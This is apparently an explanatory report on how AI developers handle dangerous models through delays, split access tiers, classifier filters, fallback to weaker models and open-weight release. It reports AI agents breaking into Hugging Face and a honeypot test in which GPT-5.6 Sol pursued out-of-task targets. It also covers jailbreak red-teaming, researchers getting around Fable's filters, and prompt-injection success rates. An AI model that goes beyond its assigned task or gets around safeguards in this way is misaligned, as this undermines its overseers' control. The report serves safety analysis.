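Whether or not a government is reviewing a model, a developer that finds it more dangerous than expected can delay it, restrict who may use it, add safeguards, or pass risky requests to a weaker model. If the developer thinks the danger is small enough, it can instead publish the parameters for anyone to download, which is the only one of these choices it can't reverse. Customers also weigh caution against risk, because a developer's caution raises the prices they pay and interrupts their work.

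### Delay

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. It says Astra was not involved, but that it wanted time to isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, but held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra until it had set higher safety and security requirements for them. It restarted a large run on 28 August. At the start of September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, so it evidently did not treat every small run as safe.

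The best evidence of improvement comes from a test in which OpenAI placed honeypots, which are tempting targets outside the assigned task. OpenAI built the test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation its agents had been taking when they broke out. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the honeypots in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. The pause may explain little of the improvement, because OpenAI had also changed Astra's training data and the way it graded the model during reinforcement learning.

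Anthropic's delay was longer, and no incident prompted it. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the model's parameters against theft and improve its alignment. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

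The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will slow AI progress very little. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the group's model predicts dangerous capabilities will arrive a median of only two or three days later, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is probably small because Anthropic did not stop its smaller-scale research, and the big run can use whatever the researchers have learned by the time it starts in January.

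Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's promises, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. He predicts that if Anthropic kept this up while AI was speeding up its own development, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

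These figures measure only how much time a delay gains, but Amodei also wanted better protection for the next model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to safety projects. Even if they stayed for only six weeks, they would contribute more than eleven person-years of work. A delay that slows the technology by three days could still be worthwhile if it makes the next model much harder to steal.

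Lifland and Amodei disagree more deeply about how long the problem will take to solve. Lifland thinks developers need many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants companies to pause now while governments negotiate a slowdown. Amodei thinks a full pause is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build the technology first. If Lifland is right about the time needed, no company can delay long enough on its own to solve the problem.

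Both companies also decided for themselves when to stop and restart. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Customers have less reason to complain, since Anthropic's delay does not affect any model already on sale.

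### One model sold as two

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its first Mythos model to selected partners. By June, it thought its safeguards were good enough to sell a model of that strength to everyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that the two models have the same trained parameters and differ only in their safeguards and in who can use them.

Fable's extra safeguards are classifiers that look for four kinds of request: hacking, biology and chemistry, attempts to distil the model, and work on building frontier AI. Network defenders who use Mythos get the model without the hacking filters. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists, who would get Fable without the biology filters but with the hacking filters. Each group therefore gets only the risky ability it needs for its work.

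One experiment helps explain the caution about biology. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that without AI the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days.

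Six pairs are too few to support firm conclusions, and none of them worked without the model. Even so, Anthropic considered their results the strongest single sign that the model might be approaching CB-2, the company's threshold for replacing the rare experts who could develop new weapons. It concluded that the model was below that threshold, but with much less confidence than for earlier models.

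Anthropic chose to launch with filters it knew were too broad rather than wait until they were more precise, so its customers bore part of the burden of the early release. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions set them off. Anthropic later revised the biology filters and says it substantially reduced false alarms.

Restricting access to a model does not protect it from theft. According to the system card, a sophisticated, well-funded state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's unfiltered biological abilities, for example by stealing its parameters. This risk makes Amodei's later decision to delay a training run for security reasons easier to understand.

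Compute thresholds and capability tests would both treat Fable and Mythos alike unless they also considered who has access and which filters are on. The two took the same compute to train and have the same underlying abilities.

### Stronger safeguards

OpenAI put more of Astra's protection into the model itself. On a set of hacking requests disguised to get past a model's training, Sol refused 59 per cent and Astra refused 91.5 per cent. OpenAI's outer filters may catch some of the rest. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI thinks are high-risk.

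Anthropic relied more on the filters around Fable. It paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said at launch that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers before they used one widely. Amazon's researchers soon got around the filters, and the US government forced Fable off the market for 19 days.

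Developers can also make the model itself worse at the dangerous task. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news report on Opus 5, says that Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of that model's training. As a result, Opus 5 has to hand over fewer requests than Fable 5 does. Honest security teams get somewhat worse performance but run into fewer false alarms.

### Passing risky requests to a weaker model

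When Fable 5's filters detect a risky request, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 can answer it instead. A researcher who asks an innocent question about viruses still gets a reasonably good answer, and someone planning an attack doesn't get Fable 5's help. OpenAI leaves it to the user to switch models. How a flagged request is handled also depends on how the customer connects to the model.

| Model and how the customer uses it | What happens when a safeguard intervenes |
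|---|---|
| Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps | Opus 4.8 answers, and the app tells the user |
| Fable 5 through the programming interface | The request fails, unless the customer has set up a fallback |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT or Codex | The user can retry on a less capable model |
| GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT or Codex, if its behaviour looks unauthorised | The user may have to review the action before the task continues |
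| GPT-6 Astra through the programming interface, if its behaviour looks unauthorised | The task stops |

Businesses use the programming interface to build models into their own software, which often runs with nobody watching. A blocked request that would briefly annoy a person using the model directly could therefore halt a company's overnight job.

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable handed over requests in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but this average is misleading for technical customers. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card, notes that Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through 20.9 per cent of its attempts at Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. On hacking tests, Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8, so a security firm without special access would pay Fable's price for much weaker help with its main business.

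Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes a more selective arrangement for the current model, in which most applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5. This split makes sense because Opus 5 also sends risky cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

A developer can offer this kind of substitution only if it has a weaker model that is safe enough to answer. Anthropic and OpenAI have several. A start-up whose only model crosses a danger threshold would have to refuse the request or rent a substitute from a competitor.

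### Open release

A developer cannot undo an open release, because it cannot delete the copies of the parameters that other people have downloaded. Before the release, it therefore has to work out how dangerous other people could make the model, including with training methods that don't exist yet.

OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters that it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could, as an attacker might. For biology, it used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, it trained the model on puzzles that required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text.

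The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. The comparison was sound because o3 was below the High threshold in both fields.

OpenAI also found that gpt-oss was at most slightly better at biology than open models already available. This is a weaker reason to release it, because each open release becomes part of the comparison for the next one, and small increases in danger from a series of developers could add up to a large one.

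By 2026, OpenAI could hardly have used the first argument for its cheapest model, Luna, which it rated High in both biology and cybersecurity. Publishing Luna's parameters would have let people run it without the monitoring that OpenAI relied on to sell it safely. A competitor can also make a capable model's abilities public by training another model on its answers and publishing that model. Anthropic gives this as a reason for filtering attempts to distil Fable.

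The permanence of an open release benefits customers because a firm that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer or a government later decides. But the firm has to run its own safeguards, which may take more expertise than a small firm has.

### What customers get for the higher price

Anthropic advises customers to start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday work, even though it charges twice as much per token for Fable 5.2. Its published results, measured mostly with the safeguards on, support this advice.

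| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, knowledge work | 41.3% | 21.3% |
| FrontierCode 2.0, programming | 49.1% | 45.5% |
| OSWorld 2.1, operating a computer | 89.3% | 87.2% |
| AA-Briefcase, knowledge work, marked against set criteria | 66.1% | 61.2% |
| AA-Briefcase, Elo rating | 1785 | 1800 |

Fable completes almost twice as much of the Remote Labor Index, which could easily justify the price. On OSWorld it leads by only about 2 points, and on AA-Briefcase which model does better depends on the scoring method. The models' general ranking is therefore a poor guide to which one a particular business should buy.

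Privacy can matter as much to customers as performance. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all customers' traffic with models of that strength for 30 days to help detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised to log any human access to the data and not to train on it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned customers that safety monitoring and possible government access to their data were now closely related. A law firm might choose a weaker model because of these privacy concerns alone.

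Anthropic has since relaxed the rule. It plans to let large customers keep the data on their own systems, where automated checks will run. Until then, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without the 30-day storage. Customers whose legitimate work in security or the life sciences triggers the filters can also apply for looser ones. Both arrangements are better suited to an organisation with lawyers and a procurement department than to a two-person start-up.

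### An illustrative choice between two models

Suppose a retailer wants an AI agent to answer 100,000 customer emails a month and make changes to orders. It could compare the models by adding up five expected costs:

monthly cost = tokens + mistakes + wrongful blocks + attacks + lost access

The example uses the output prices of Opus 5.5 ($20 per million tokens) for the flagship and Haiku 5.5 (from $0.50) for the smaller model. It also uses Anthropic's success rates for hidden-instruction attacks within 15 attempts, 1.0 per cent against Opus and 7.1 per cent against Haiku. All the other numbers are invented:

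- Each email takes 5,000 output tokens, and the cost of input tokens is left out.
- The flagship makes mistakes on 2 per cent of emails and the smaller model on 4 per cent. Each mistake costs $2 to correct.
- Safeguards wrongly block 1 per cent of emails on the flagship and 0.1 per cent on the smaller model. Staff answer those by hand for $4 each.
- One determined attacker tries each month, and a successful attack costs $50,000.
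- The flagship has a 1 per cent chance each month of a sudden withdrawal, which would cost $60,000. The smaller model has none.

| Expected monthly cost | Flagship | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $10,000 | $250 |
| Mistakes | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Wrongful blocks | $4,000 | $400 |
| Attacks | $500 | $3,550 |
| Lost access | $600 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$19,100** | **$12,200** |

The smaller model is cheaper by $6,900 a month, but that difference depends on what a successful attack would cost. The two models break even when an attack would cost about $163,000. If the agent can issue refunds and read customers' payment details, and a successful attack would cost $500,000, the flagship's total rises to $23,600 and the smaller model's to $44,150.

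The kind of work can also change which model is the better choice. Haiku's failure rate was 24.4 per cent when it operated a computer through its screen. If the retailer's agent worked that way and the flagship's rate stayed at 1.0 per cent, the smaller model would cost $20,850 a month even with a $50,000 loss. The smaller model would also lose its advantage if it made mistakes on more than about 7.5 per cent of emails.

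The retailer can also change the model's job, for example by having a person approve every refund and every request for payment details. If that reduced the possible loss from an attack from $500,000 to $50,000, the smaller model with approvals would be the cheapest choice, as long as the approvals cost less than $11,400 a month.

A 1 per cent chance of losing $5 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $50,000, but a small retailer that could not survive the larger loss should be willing to pay extra to avoid it. The retailer can estimate how often each model makes mistakes by running both on several hundred old emails. It can't measure the cost of an attack that hasn't happened, but it can limit that cost by restricting what the agent is allowed to do.
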